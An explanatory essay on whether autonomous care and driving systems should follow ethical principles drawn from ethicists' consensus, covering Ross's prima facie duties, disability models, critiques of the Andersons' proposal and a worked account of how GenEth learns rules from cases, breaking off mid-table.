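# Should autonomous systems follow principles agreed by ethicists? The proposal, and the groups it may not fit

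## What the question is and what a reader needs to know first

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines themselves act ethically. This requires choosing which ethics to give them, and people disagree about where those ethics should come from. In *GenEth* (2014), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson proposed that autonomous systems act on explicit principles drawn from a consensus of ethicists. Critics answer that ethicists' consensus may not match how disabled people see themselves, and that ethics varies between societies and cultures. Others would leave the choice to the public, or to the people the machines act on.

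### A refused pill

Suppose a robot in an assisted-living home brings a resident her pill, and she says no. The robot can accept her refusal, remind her later, or message a nurse.

The Andersons built a working version of this. *Robot Be Good*, their 2010 article in Scientific American, describes how they used Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. It could find the patient, bring her the medicine, talk with her and e-mail an "overseer", typically a physician. The overseer first told the robot when she should take the medicine, the most harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to occur, and the most good the medicine could do and how long before that good was lost. From this the robot calculated how far each option satisfied or violated three duties: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent harm, and to respect the patient's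 autonomy. These levels changed over time. The robot reminded the patient once doing so became ethically preferable to leaving her alone, and it e-mailed the overseer only when she could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care, gave the example that the robot wouldn't report a skipped painkiller but would report a refused dose of insulin.

Most people would probably find that sensible, but it depended on judgments made before the resident spoke. A physician had put a number on the harm. Somebody had chosen those three duties and left out others, such as respecting her privacy. The Andersons had assumed that the patient was a competent adult, which is sometimes what is in dispute. And somebody had decided how much harm it takes to outweigh a refusal. The physician, the engineers and the company that sells the robot already influence that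 decision. The argument is mostly about whether ethicists, the residents or the voting public should make it.

### Some terms

In this report, an autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The robot qualifies because nobody approves the e-mail to the nurse. Software without a body can qualify too.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) explains that most of the ethics of AI concerns people's conduct, namely how developers should design these systems and where others should or shouldn't use them. Machine ethics is the smaller branch, about how the machine itself behaves. Buying the robot so the home can dismiss two night nurses is a matter for the larger branch, while machine ethics covers whether the robot should wake the remaining nurse over a refused pill.

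An ethicist is a person trained in moral philosophy or applied ethics whose expert judgement others seek. A consensus of ethicists is agreement on which features of a case matter and which action is right. Two ethicists can reach it while disagreeing about nearly everything in moral theory. For example, both may want the robot to report the refused insulin, one because this prevents suffering and the other because the home owes its residents care.

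### Duties that can lose

The robot's three duties conflict, and the Andersons' approach to such conflicts comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagined promising to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then being able to prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He would break the promise. Some philosophers of his day explained this by saying that breaking it does more good. Ross disagreed. He thought he had a duty to keep promises and a duty to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances relieving distress was "more of a duty". He argued that if keeping the promise and helping somebody else would do exactly the same amount of good, he would not hesitate to keep the promise, whereas a person who counted only the good should be indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* gives a stronger example,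 also from Ross, in which keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good and breaking it would produce 101 for James. Ross thought the promise should still be kept unless the gap were much larger.

A prima facie duty is one that binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross apologised for the phrase because the Latin means "at first sight", which suggests a duty that may turn out never to have existed. He meant a duty that remains real even when overridden. For example, when the robot reports the resident who refused her insulin, its duty to respect her refusal is outweighed but still exists.

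Ross listed seven kinds of duty: keeping promises, repairing one's own wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring others. He later folded justice and self-improvement into doing good, which leaves five. He thought the duty not to injure was generally more binding than the duty to do good, so in general one may not kill one person to keep another alive. He gave no ranking beyond rough tendencies like that. He held that a person has to study the situation until he forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing than the others.

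John Rawls, the American political philosopher, complained forty years later that a view that stops there is only half a conception of justice, because it gives people no reasoned way to weigh one claim against another. People can perhaps manage without one, but the robot of 2010 had no considered opinions to fall back on, so someone had to program the weighing into it. The Andersons call a rule for this weighing a principle. It determines which of two actions is ethically preferable, given how far each satisfies or violates each duty.

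Ross also treated the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. At other times he appealed to the "plain man", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is a problem for him if the two disagree. The problem is more acute if the educated people are ethicists and they disagree with people who use wheelchairs.

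### Following a principle, and being merely safe

James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* distinguishes four kinds of agent. The weakest is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Next are implicit ethical agents, whose makers have built an ethical concern into the design, usually safety or security. Examples include a pill dispenser that locks after one dose to prevent an overdose, a device that warns a pilot when the ground is near, and a cash machine that has to pay out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent works from general principles, applies them to varied situations, and can reach a reasonable resolution when they conflict. The strongest kind is the full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, with consciousness and free will. The Andersons don't claim to be building full ethical agents. Writing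 in Poulsen and colleagues' paper, they count it as an advantage that their machines are not, and they ultimately want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its misconduct.

The categories are rough. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines an agent, so one can argue about whether an autopilot is one. Czyszczoń (2025) has re-examined the scheme in light of the European Union's AI Act. The contrast between the dispenser's lock and Nao's principle is still useful here. Put in English, the principle was that a health care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. A resident can read that principle, object to it, and ask what counts as harm and who decided, whereas the dispenser has no stated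 principle for her to question. The Andersons give this openness as a reason for using principles, since a robot that has them can cite them when asked to justify its actions.

### Two models of disability

What counts as harm depends partly on what one thinks disability is. On the medical model, disability results from a defect or illness in a person's body or mind, and the remedy is treatment or rehabilitation. The social model separates disability from impairment. A woman who cannot walk has an impairment, but a building with stairs and no ramp disables her. The British sociologist Michael Oliver described disability as "something imposed on top of our impairments" by needless isolation and exclusion. Carnevale (2015), in *Robots, Disability, and Good Human Life*, traces a similar shift in the international classifications. The 1980 version defined disability as the inability to do things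 in the manner considered normal for a human being, while the 2001 version described how a person functions in a given environment. Neither model has satisfied everyone. Tom Shakespeare and Nicholas Watson, whom Carnevale quotes, object that a theory which leaves out impairment ignores a major part of disabled people's lives. Carnevale thinks the opposition between the two models is outdated and treats disability as a condition that any human being may come to have.

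The robot's designers cannot entirely avoid the issue, because the medical and social views may well lead to different figures for "maximum harm". If the resident refuses a sedative because it leaves her too drowsy to steer her powered wheelchair, someone with a medical view will be inclined to record that she failed to follow her treatment. On the social view, the first question is why the dose is given at ten, and whether that time suits her day or the staff's rounds.

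### Differing beliefs, and relativism

Moral beliefs vary, and they change over time even within one profession. The American Medical Association adopted its first code of ethics in 1847 but did not specify honesty as something doctors owe their patients until the 1980s, as Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) note in *Building a companion*.

Moral relativism is a thesis about what such variation means. It holds that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a society or a person. If the doctors of 1950 and their society approved of hiding a grave diagnosis, a relativist would say that a doctor who hid one did nothing wrong by the standards that applied, and that there are no further standards to appeal to. An opponent of relativism can agree that they approved of it and still say that those doctors owed their patients the truth and failed to see it. So a survey showing that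 people in two countries want different things from a care robot does not establish relativism, though one could still think relativism best explains the findings.

Even if relativism were refuted, the variation in moral views would still cause problems. A robot that followed the one correct rule would be working among people who thought the rule was wrong, and some of them would switch it off.

### Right, knowledge and authority

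People tend to treat three separate questions as one here: what is right, who is best placed to know it, and who has the authority to decide it for others.

Suppose the resident takes the pill, a diuretic, for a weak heart, and refuses it today because she is going on an outing and the coach has no toilet. Whether the robot should tell the nurse is a question about what is right. The doctor knows what a missed dose does to a heart like hers, and the resident knows how much the outing matters to her. An ethicist may be better than either of them at noticing that the home treats a similar refusal quite differently when the resident argues back. But this knowledge doesn't determine who gets to decide. The resident may still have the right to refuse the pill even if the doctor is right about the dose and the ethicist is right about how to weigh the considerations.

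Moor gives the example of a robot that is perfectly competent to choose what somebody should eat next. She would probably, and justifiably, still prefer to choose for herself. But Moor thinks it might be wise to let a competent machine distribute aid when the people in charge are too biased or inept, as he thought they were in the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina.

People who say that ethicists should write the rules because they know more ethics are inferring authority from knowledge, and it is a further leap to say that whatever rules the residents pick are right because they have to live with them, since that infers rightness from authority. Relativism about societies, if it were true, would give these inferences some support, because what is right would then depend on what the society holds, and its members would be well placed to know it. Anyone who rejects relativism has to argue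 for each step separately. The case for ethicists' consensus rests mainly on a claim about knowledge, while the demand that an affected group (the people a system's actions affect, whether or not they had a say in its rules) should set the rules is often a claim about authority. Two people can therefore argue for a long time without noticing that they are answering different questions.

### Where the question arises in 2026

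The reminding robot was a demonstration in 2010. Washington State began in 2026 to pay for a device that does part of the same job, through Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The device, ElliQ, looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it, and Intuition Robotics designed it for older people who live alone. It can keep track of a user's medications by itself and notify a caregiver if the user is unwell. It cannot access the user's financial data, even if the user asks it to.

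ElliQ's rules came from the company that makes it, not from a consensus of ethicists. The company's founder drafted the first principles in 2016, before there was a product, and the team has revised them as problems came up. Berlinger and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, go through the resulting rules line by line. The rules commit the company to letting the user's wishes guide every interaction and to sharing her data only with her explicit and specific permission. ElliQ promotes a goal suggested by a caregiver only once she agrees to it, but health professionals can set her medication instructions if she has connected the device to them.

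When a patient refused a pill, Nao notified the overseer once harm was near, whatever the patient wanted. Read literally, ElliQ's code instead allows the device to report a refusal only if the user has agreed to let it do so. But the code also requires the device always to act in her best interest, and the two requirements conflict if she refuses a dose of insulin. The company has to decide which takes priority. Government agencies reviewed ElliQ before hosting its pilots, but Berlinger and colleagues note that an institution's AI governance committee is unlikely to review a product sold directly to the public.

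Robots of this type run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and the same question applies to those models. Some developers train them on written rules of conduct, and large developers may also hire in-house philosophers to map how their chatbots behave morally. An older person who talks to such a robot at home may therefore be affected by two sets of rules, one from the company that made the robot and one from the company that trained the model.

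## The case for rules drawn from ethicists' agreement

The Andersons have made the same argument, with small changes, for more than a decade. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) argues that designers cannot foresee every ethical problem their machines will face, so the machines need general principles. Ethicists agree about many particular cases, and the principles can be drawn from those cases. There should be enough agreement to do this, because people agree more readily on how machines ought to treat them than on how they ought to treat each other. A machine that acts on explicit principles can also justify what it does.

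### Problems the designers did not foresee

Engineers have mostly dealt with ethics by blocking particular bad behaviours in advance. Anderson and Anderson think this restricts machines needlessly and leaves out half of ethics, because acting well also means doing good, and nobody can list every way of doing good beforehand. They imagine a robot called EthEl in an assisted-living home. A resident in the middle of a conversation tells it he will take his medicine later. Waiting does little harm at this point, so EthEl accepts this, continues its rounds and fetches a book that somebody can't reach. When the man is close to being in a lot of pain without the dose, EthEl reminds him again and then fetches a nurse, much as Nao e-mailed its overseer. It then recharges its batteries, which is now more important than anything else it could do.

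EthEl's designers wrote no instruction for a man who is busy talking. The robot repeatedly ranks all its possible actions, including charging, by one principle. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), two Greek philosophers interviewed the couple and asked how a machine would recognise an ethical situation. Susan Anderson replied that it wouldn't have to, since the principle covers all its actions, however trivial. The philosophers also asked whether a machine might never decide between two duties. Michael Anderson recalled a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time," and said he would have the machine pick either duty when time is up.

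The best-known criticism of this kind of project is van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They point out that people already make dangerous machines safer by adding safety features and limiting where they are used. Lifts have door sensors, for example, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, could not predict its next move, but this was harmless because it could only play Go. They argue that if harm is the worry, engineers should build safe robots and stop calling them moral, which can lead users to think the robots care about them.

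The Andersons replied a year later in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues. They said safety isn't enough because the best action sometimes does some harm. For example, a robot minding a small child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a car. They added that there are too few human carers, so not building such machines also has a drawback. Their argument seems right for a robot with a broad job, since a care home isn't a closed setting like a Go board, but it is less convincing for narrow devices. A home that worries about how a robot will handle refusals could buy a locking pill dispenser instead, which would lack EthEl's tact but need much less ethics.

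### Agreement that gets little attention

Ethicists still disagree about some issues, such as abortion. Anderson and Anderson argue in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that sceptics focus on such disputes and overlook settled issues, such as the wrongness of slavery. They expect the most agreement in medical ethics, because doctors, nurses, insurers and hospital ethics boards had pressing problems to resolve and discussed specific cases at length.

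One of the Andersons' cases is a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands the consequences, and the complications the drug would probably prevent are unlikely to be severe. The Andersons say medical ethicists would have the doctor accept his refusal rather than try to change his mind. This is a more useful example than slavery because some relatives or doctors might keep pressing him.

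The researchers took their answers about what medical ethicists would say from a 1989 discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. They wrote that they believed there was a consensus among bioethicists that these answers were correct. They may well be right, but they did not count how many bioethicists agreed. The later test of their program GenEth asked only five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project.

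The Andersons don't claim that ethicists agree about everything, and they would not let machines act where ethicists don't.

### How machines should treat us

The proposal depends heavily on the claim that people will agree more about how machines should behave than about how people should. Otherwise, the disputes of ordinary ethics would presumably carry over to robots. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) repeats the claim almost word for word from the 2015 paper, which cites no evidence for it. The Andersons' reason for believing it has to do with self-interest.

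Anderson and Anderson ask the reader to imagine having promised to clean an elderly parent's gutters. A friend to whom the reader owes a favour then rings to ask for a lift because her car has broken down. Ross would weigh the promise against gratitude and the good that either kind of help would do. The Andersons worry that people will emphasise whichever duty supports what they already want to do, so that someone who hates ladders will give more weight to the favour he owes his friend. He has no such personal interest at stake when he thinks about what a robot should do. In their 2019 reply, they compare thinking about robots in this way to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be in society, and so have to consider that they might be among the worst off.

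The comparison with Rawls's veil is limited because the people who write rules for a care robot know whether they are disabled, which people behind the veil don't. They can also usually guess whether they will be the resident, the daughter who gets the phone call or the owner of the home. Each of these people has an interest in how readily the robot fetches a nurse, so handing the job to a robot removes only the self-interest of the person who would otherwise have done it.

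There is some evidence that people agree about simple tasks. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) reports a representative survey in which three quarters of respondents approved of using a technically mature robot to remind people to take medicine, eat or drink. Sixty-five percent approved of one that helps people up after a fall, and half approved of one that helps them use the toilet. But respondents were judging whether to use a robot at all, not what it should do when the resident says no.

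### Reasons a machine can give

When EthEl fetches the nurse, people can trace the decision to a clause of its principle, the cases that clause came from and the people who judged them. Anderson and Anderson think a robot could justify its action by analogy with those cases. They contrast this with systems that learn from huge amounts of unvetted data in ways nobody can inspect. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson also doubted that deep learning, the method behind such systems, had much to offer machine ethics, because there was so little data on ethics to learn from. His doubt looks weaker now, because the language models in today's companion robots are built with deep learning and discuss moral cases fluently. But it is still hard to trace one of their answers back to the judgements behind it.

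Keeping the principle in one place makes it easier to inspect, but also easier to tamper with. The roboticist Alan Winfield, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, reports turning an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code.

Knowing where a rule came from also doesn't show that the rule is right. A resident who hears that ethicists judged a similar case the same way learns whose judgment to dispute, which is useful, but she may still have a good argument against it.

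### What ethics might gain

The Andersons think the exercise would improve ethics as well as machines. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said in 2006 that "AI makes Philosophy honest." Suppose ethicists say that staff should accept one resident's refusal and challenge another's, though on paper the two cases look the same. A person might never notice the contradiction, but a program that stores both cases in the same format will flag it. The ethicists then have to find a difference that nobody wrote down (such as a nurse's remark that frightened the second resident) or admit that one verdict was wrong.

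They also believe their program found a principle that ethicists had been following without stating it. The principle is close to the rule Nao followed, except that a doctor should challenge only refusals that aren't fully autonomous. If ethicists still disagree after this, they will at least know exactly what they disagree about.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that building such machines would teach us much about human morality, because experiments suggest that emotion, irrelevant features of the situation and our evolutionary past shape people's moral judgments, while ethical theory has little influence. But the two sides are mostly addressing different questions, since the Andersons hope to learn how people ought to decide, even if people actually decide quite differently.

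The critics also worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them, citing Aristotle's view that moral understanding comes through practice. The Andersons reply that robots could serve as role models, and that other people get hurt while humanity practises. The predictions on both sides are speculative.

### Why ask ethicists?

One reason to give ethicists' moral decisions more weight than other people's is that ethics takes much study and experience. Anderson and Anderson (2007) make this point in *Machine Ethics* and say that AI researchers should respect ethicists' expertise, just as ethicists should respect theirs. In the interview with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson said that people can't see why anyone would need a moral expert because they decide moral questions every day, but that their intuitive decisions are partial and inconsistent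 and take in too few of the relevant factors.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer gave the classic version of this argument in a short 1972 article, *Moral Experts*. He was answering philosophers such as A. J. Ayer and C. D. Broad, who thought their profession had no special knowledge of right and wrong. Singer granted that if everyone shared a moral code and could easily see how to apply it, an expert would have nothing to do. But in practice, he argued, someone who wants to act rightly has to gather the facts, decide which of them matter, combine them with a moral view she has thought through, and guard against favouring herself. Moral philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and can think about these questions full time. Singer concluded that they should reach sound conclusions more often than other people do, though not always.

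The Andersons' proposal relies on the middle step of Singer's argument, that training and time make moral judgement more reliable. It also relies on two claims that Singer's argument doesn't provide. The first is that when ethicists agree, they are probably right, and don't agree merely because they have read the same books. The second is that their knowledge gives them authority.

Singer's argument also fits awkwardly with the Andersons'. His is strongest for hard questions, where study helps most, while the Andersons want cases that ethicists find clear. If a case is that clear, perhaps the nurses and residents would have given the same answer without the ethicists. The Andersons could reply that some cases become clear only after study, as the antibiotic refusal may have done, and that the skill lies partly in noticing which features matter. That is plausible, but it makes choosing the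 features the important part of the job, and an ethicist who has never lived in a care home may not be the best person to think of them all. Susan Anderson does ask for applied ethicists who know the field, and she has come to accept some role for public opinion on driverless cars.

### Agreement in place of truth

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objection about moral knowledge bears most directly on consensus. They argue that a machine can reason better than people only by some standard of moral truth, and every account of how we could know such truths faces serious philosophical objections. The consistency that machine ethicists advertise is worth having only if the truths are known in advance, but the reason for giving machines principles was that nobody could predict the situations they would face. The critics' example is a car that drives off a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save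 five people in another car, which not everyone would call correct.

In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons call it unfair to reject a whole field over extreme dilemmas. Their eldercare robot has to choose between reminding a patient and leaving him alone, or between offering help and charging its battery, and few of these choices are matters of life and death. The Andersons add that a learned principle can ideally guide the machine well even in situations nobody anticipated, and that humans have a poor record by comparison.

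This deals with the car on the cliff but not with the general point. Ethicists have agreed only about the cases they considered. The robot's principle extends their verdicts to other cases, assuming they are relevantly similar, and the Andersons call such verdicts provisional. If a new case differs in a way no ethicist thought to mention, the robot won't take it into account.

The same paper contains an accidental test of sorts, because several contributors answered van Wynsberghe and Robbins's question about whether a robot should bring an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons see a conflict between respecting autonomy and preventing harm. If the doctor has told the robot to report heavy drinking, they think it should contact the doctor and not bring the wine. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, would always put wellbeing before pleasure. The philosopher Erica Neely thinks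 it depends on what the robot is for. A robot that looks after a person's health should probably refuse, because the person accepted it on those terms, though in palliative care the harm might hardly matter. A robot that serves as a second pair of hands, like an extendable grabber, should bring the wine without evaluating the request.

These answers may not conflict, because the case left out details and the contributors might agree once they knew them. But the Andersons' answer does not depend on the details Neely raises, which are the robot's purpose and what its user consented to.

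Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. The Andersons reply that machines whose actions matter ethically are arriving anyway, and will have no ethical constraints unless people insist on them.

### Councils and focus groups

In practice, ethics councils and expert panels come closest to a consensus of ethicists. The German Ethics Council is an independent body that advises the country's government and parliament. Its members include lawyers, doctors and theologians as well as philosophers, so it isn't quite what the Andersons have in mind. Its opinion on care robots covers both older people and younger people with lasting, severe disabilities. In 2017 about 3.4 million people in Germany needed care, and 1.15 million staff and four to five million relatives looked after them.

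The German Ethics Council holds that the well-being of the people receiving care must determine how, and how far, robots are used, and that robots should complement human care, not replace it. It also holds that only persons can be moral agents, and that a robot that chose its own goals would be undesirable even if engineers could build one. The Andersons could accept most of this, but it is guidance for the people who develop, buy and use robots, and a robot could not act on it directly. For example, the principle of well-being doesn't determine whether a robot should report a refused pill when the resident and the nurse disagree about what the resident's well-being requires.

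The Council thinks careful ethical analysis is especially important here because people who need care are often in a weak position to press their own claims. This could equally be a reason to consult them. The Council also notes that the German parliament's technology assessment office warned in 2018 that nobody yet understood the practical effects of these technologies well enough to define suitable ethical and legal standards.

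A more recent attempt deals more closely with individual robots. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, searched four databases for work on values in social robotics and narrowed 2,079 records to 43 papers, from which they drew up a list of 24 topics under nine values. They then invited fourteen European experts in the philosophy and ethics of technology to review the list. Six agreed and met online in two focus groups of about two hours each.

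The experts changed a good deal. They replaced "honour" with dignity, and equality with equity, meaning that a robot should treat people according to their needs rather than all alike. They also separated agency (here, physical freedom) from autonomy (freedom of thought). The final list has 26 topics under eight values, and the researchers turned it into a web tool for robot designers, the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass. The designer describes the planned robot, answers questions about each topic and can follow links to the relevant papers.

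A few hours with ethicists produced a shared list of what matters. For the Andersons, consensus also means agreement on what to do, which the tool leaves to the designer. In the case of the refused insulin, the designer would find both safety and the user's control on the list, with no ranking between them.

Abbo and colleagues acknowledge that their experts mostly represent Western perspectives, and that children, parents and caregivers might see things differently. They also excluded physical assistive technologies from their search, so the literature behind the list leaves out many of the machines disabled people use most.

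## How agreed cases become a rule that a robot can follow

The Andersons built GenEth to try to rank values, which lists of values don't do. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, along with the right action in each, and the program searches for a principle that gives the same answers and also covers new cases.

### Turning a case into numbers

GenEth stores an action as a list of whole numbers that record how far the action satisfies or violates each duty. Anderson and Anderson derive these duties from features, the things about an action that matter ethically, such as harm or respect for a person's autonomy. Each feature brings a duty either to minimise it, as with harm, or to maximise it, as with respect for autonomy. A feature gets a positive number if the action has it and a negative number if the action lacks it. An action that involves one degree of harm therefore has a value of 1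 for harm and scores −1 on the duty to minimise harm.

The program stores a case as the difference between two actions' scores. Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* describes a patient who refuses medication and will come to some harm without it. Notifying an overseer scores 1 for minimising harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, or (1, −1). Not notifying scores (−1, 1). If the ethicists prefer notifying, the program subtracts the second list from the first and stores (2, −2), which means notifying is two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy. It also subtracts the first list from the second and stores the result, (−2, 2), as a negative case, a comparison that the principle must reject.

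The principle consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound on the difference for every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the bounds in at least one clause:

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ) or (Δd₁ ≥ w₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ wₙ) or …

Here Δd₁ is the difference on the first duty, and v₁ and w₁ are its bounds in two different clauses. A bound of 1 requires a gain on that duty, while a bound of −1 allows a small loss.

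### Two driving cases, step by step

The worked example in the GenEth paper is a car that can take over from its driver. In Case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead. The ethicist identifies three features (preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy) and decides that the car should leave the driver alone. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). Either way the car misses the object and leaves its lane, so only autonomy differs. Subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives the positive case, (0, 0, 2), and the reverse subtraction gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2).

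Scores run from −1 to 1 at this stage, so differences run from −2 to 2. GenEth starts with the loosest possible bounds, (−2, −2, −2), which every comparison meets, including the negative case that the rule must reject. It then raises the bounds until the negative case fails, and raising the autonomy bound to −1 is enough. After one case, the rule is that an action is preferable if it scores no more than 1 point below the alternative on the driver's autonomy.

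In Case 2, the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take control. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1), so the positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The first rule gives the wrong answer here because taking control scores 2 lower on autonomy.

GenEth returns to (−2, −2, −2). Raising the lane and autonomy bounds to −1 excludes both negative cases, but it also excludes the right answer to Case 2. So the program adds a second clause and raises its lane bound to 1, which admits Case 2 and still excludes both negative cases. An action is now preferable if it is at least 1 better at staying in lane, or no more than 1 worse on each of lane and autonomy.

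Four more cases bring in two more duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. One is a driver speeding to hospital with a passenger, whom the car should leave alone. The others are a bale of hay that the driver is braking for with another vehicle close behind, a driver far over the limit for no apparent reason, and a pedestrian whom the driver hasn't begun to brake for. In these three the car should take control. From all six cases GenEth learned that an action is preferable if any of these holds:

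- it is at least 1 better at staying in lane;
- it is at least 1 better at preventing a collision;
- it is at least 1 better at preventing imminent harm;
- it is at least 1 better at keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 worse on imminent harm;
- it is no more than 1 worse on lane, autonomy, speed limit and imminent harm.

Readers can check this by hand, and doing so reveals a small error. The paper matches Case 1 to the fourth clause and the reckless speeder to the fifth, but the numbers work only if the two clauses are swapped.

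The principle also has a gap. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a child, and the car could take over and hold the lane. Taking control is 2 better on staying in lane and 2 worse on imminent harm, so it is preferable under the first clause. Leaving the driver alone is 2 better on imminent harm, so it is preferable under the third. The principle therefore ranks the two equally, and a system that follows Anderson and Anderson's scheme may pick either of two equally ranked actions. Entering the swerve as a seventh case would force GenEth to tighten the first clause, most simply by adding a limit on harm. The Andersons say that six cases don't cover everything such a car should do and that more would refine the principle, but someone has to think of a case before it can be added.

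A simpler design would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the scores. The Andersons rejected it because they had proved in 2006 that fixed weights can't capture the relationships between duties. They also wanted a method that gives readable reasons and can learn from few examples, since cases that ethicists agree on are scarce. Fixed weights are enough for their six driving cases, however. A weight of 2 for staying in lane and for preventing imminent harm, and 1 for every other duty, reproduces all six verdicts and also lets the driver swerve. Other weights would fit the six cases too, but some of them would keep the car in its lane.

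### When two verdicts clash

GenEth starts without a list of features. Users identify them by working through cases, often because two verdicts conflict. When the program finds opposite verdicts on two cases that have the same features to the same degree, it prompts the user to change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen the range of values for a feature they share.

In another account of GenEth, Anderson and Anderson give the example of a medication-reminding system that has to decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses a dose. In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the dose, and the system should notify. In the second, the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the system shouldn't notify. The user entered benefit as a feature of the second case. Because the preferred action, not notifying, was the one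 without the benefit, GenEth inferred a duty to minimise benefit and prompted the user to confirm it. The user declined. That left the preferred action with nothing in its favour, which GenEth doesn't allow, so it prompted for another feature. The user added respect for autonomy, then went back and scored the first case for it too.

In the third case, the drug would make debilitating symptoms disappear, and the system should notify. But the scores were the same as for the drug that brought a little comfort, where the system should not notify. The user resolved the contradiction by widening the range for benefit, so that notifying now scored 2 and not notifying −2. Later the user entered a case in which a patient would benefit only a little but didn't respond to the reminder at all. The system should notify here too, which again contradicted the case about comfort, so the user added a new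 feature, interaction, and a duty to maximise it.

When the program finds a contradiction, the user decides how to resolve it. In the case of the debilitating symptoms, another user might have left the benefit score alone and scored the loss of autonomy lower, or decided that the system should keep quiet. Each choice could lead to a different principle. Anderson and Anderson left the features open to minimise bias in the program, and that seems to have worked, but the user's bias can still enter at every prompt.

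### The medication principle

After the first three of these cases, GenEth had learned that notifying is preferable to not notifying if at least one of the following is true:

- the difference on minimising harm is at least 1;
- the difference on maximising benefit is at least 3;
- the difference on harm is at least −1, on benefit at least −3, and on autonomy at least −1.

The case of the silent patient later led to another clause, for a difference of at least 1 on interaction, and to a bound of −1 on interaction in the last clause. The three-clause version gives the same answers as a principle from the Andersons' earlier research, where they had fixed the duties and their ranges in advance. They consider this a first validation of GenEth. It shows that the program can recover the duties from cases, though the cases came from the same project.

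Suppose the resident skips her diuretic because she is going on a coach trip, and her doctor has recorded that missing the dose loses her a small benefit but does no harm. Notifying then scores (0, 1, −1) for harm, benefit and autonomy, and not notifying scores (0, −1, 1), so the difference is (0, 2, −2). This does not satisfy the rule, because the harm difference is below 1, the benefit difference is below 3, and −2 on autonomy fails the last clause. With the actions swapped, the difference is (0, −2, 2), which meets the last clause, so the system does not notify.

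If the doctor had recorded one degree of harm, notifying would score 1 on harm and not notifying would score −1, and the difference of 2 would satisfy the first clause. Autonomy doesn't appear in that clause, so it would make no difference how strongly the resident objected or how good her reasons were. The result depends entirely on whether somebody recorded harm for a missed dose, and a disabled resident and her doctor may disagree about whether missing it is harmful.

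### Inside the eldercare robot

Deciding whether to notify takes a single comparison. The Andersons later worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on an eldercare robot that ranks six actions at once, and Anderson and colleagues ran it in simulation and in a physical robot. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives the clearest account of how it works.

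The robot works from ten perceptions, each true or false: its battery is low, its battery is fully charged, it is time for a medication reminder, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused the medication, there is "no interaction", there is "persistent immobility", the robot has tried to engage the patient, the robot has given a warning, and the patient has ignored the warning. A decision tree turns these into a table that scores every action on every duty. The robot then sorts the actions by its ten-clause principle and carries out the top one.

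The six actions are to charge the battery, remind the patient, engage a patient who has been still for a certain time, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, and go back to a waiting position to seek a task. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give the table for a moment when the robot chooses to remind the patient. Reminding scores 1 for honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, which settles the matter. Liao and colleagues give the values for what happens next if the robot has reminded the patient, its battery is full and the patient has refused. The actions run here from the most to the least preferable:

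| Duty | Warn | Notify | Seek task | Charge | Engage | Remind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
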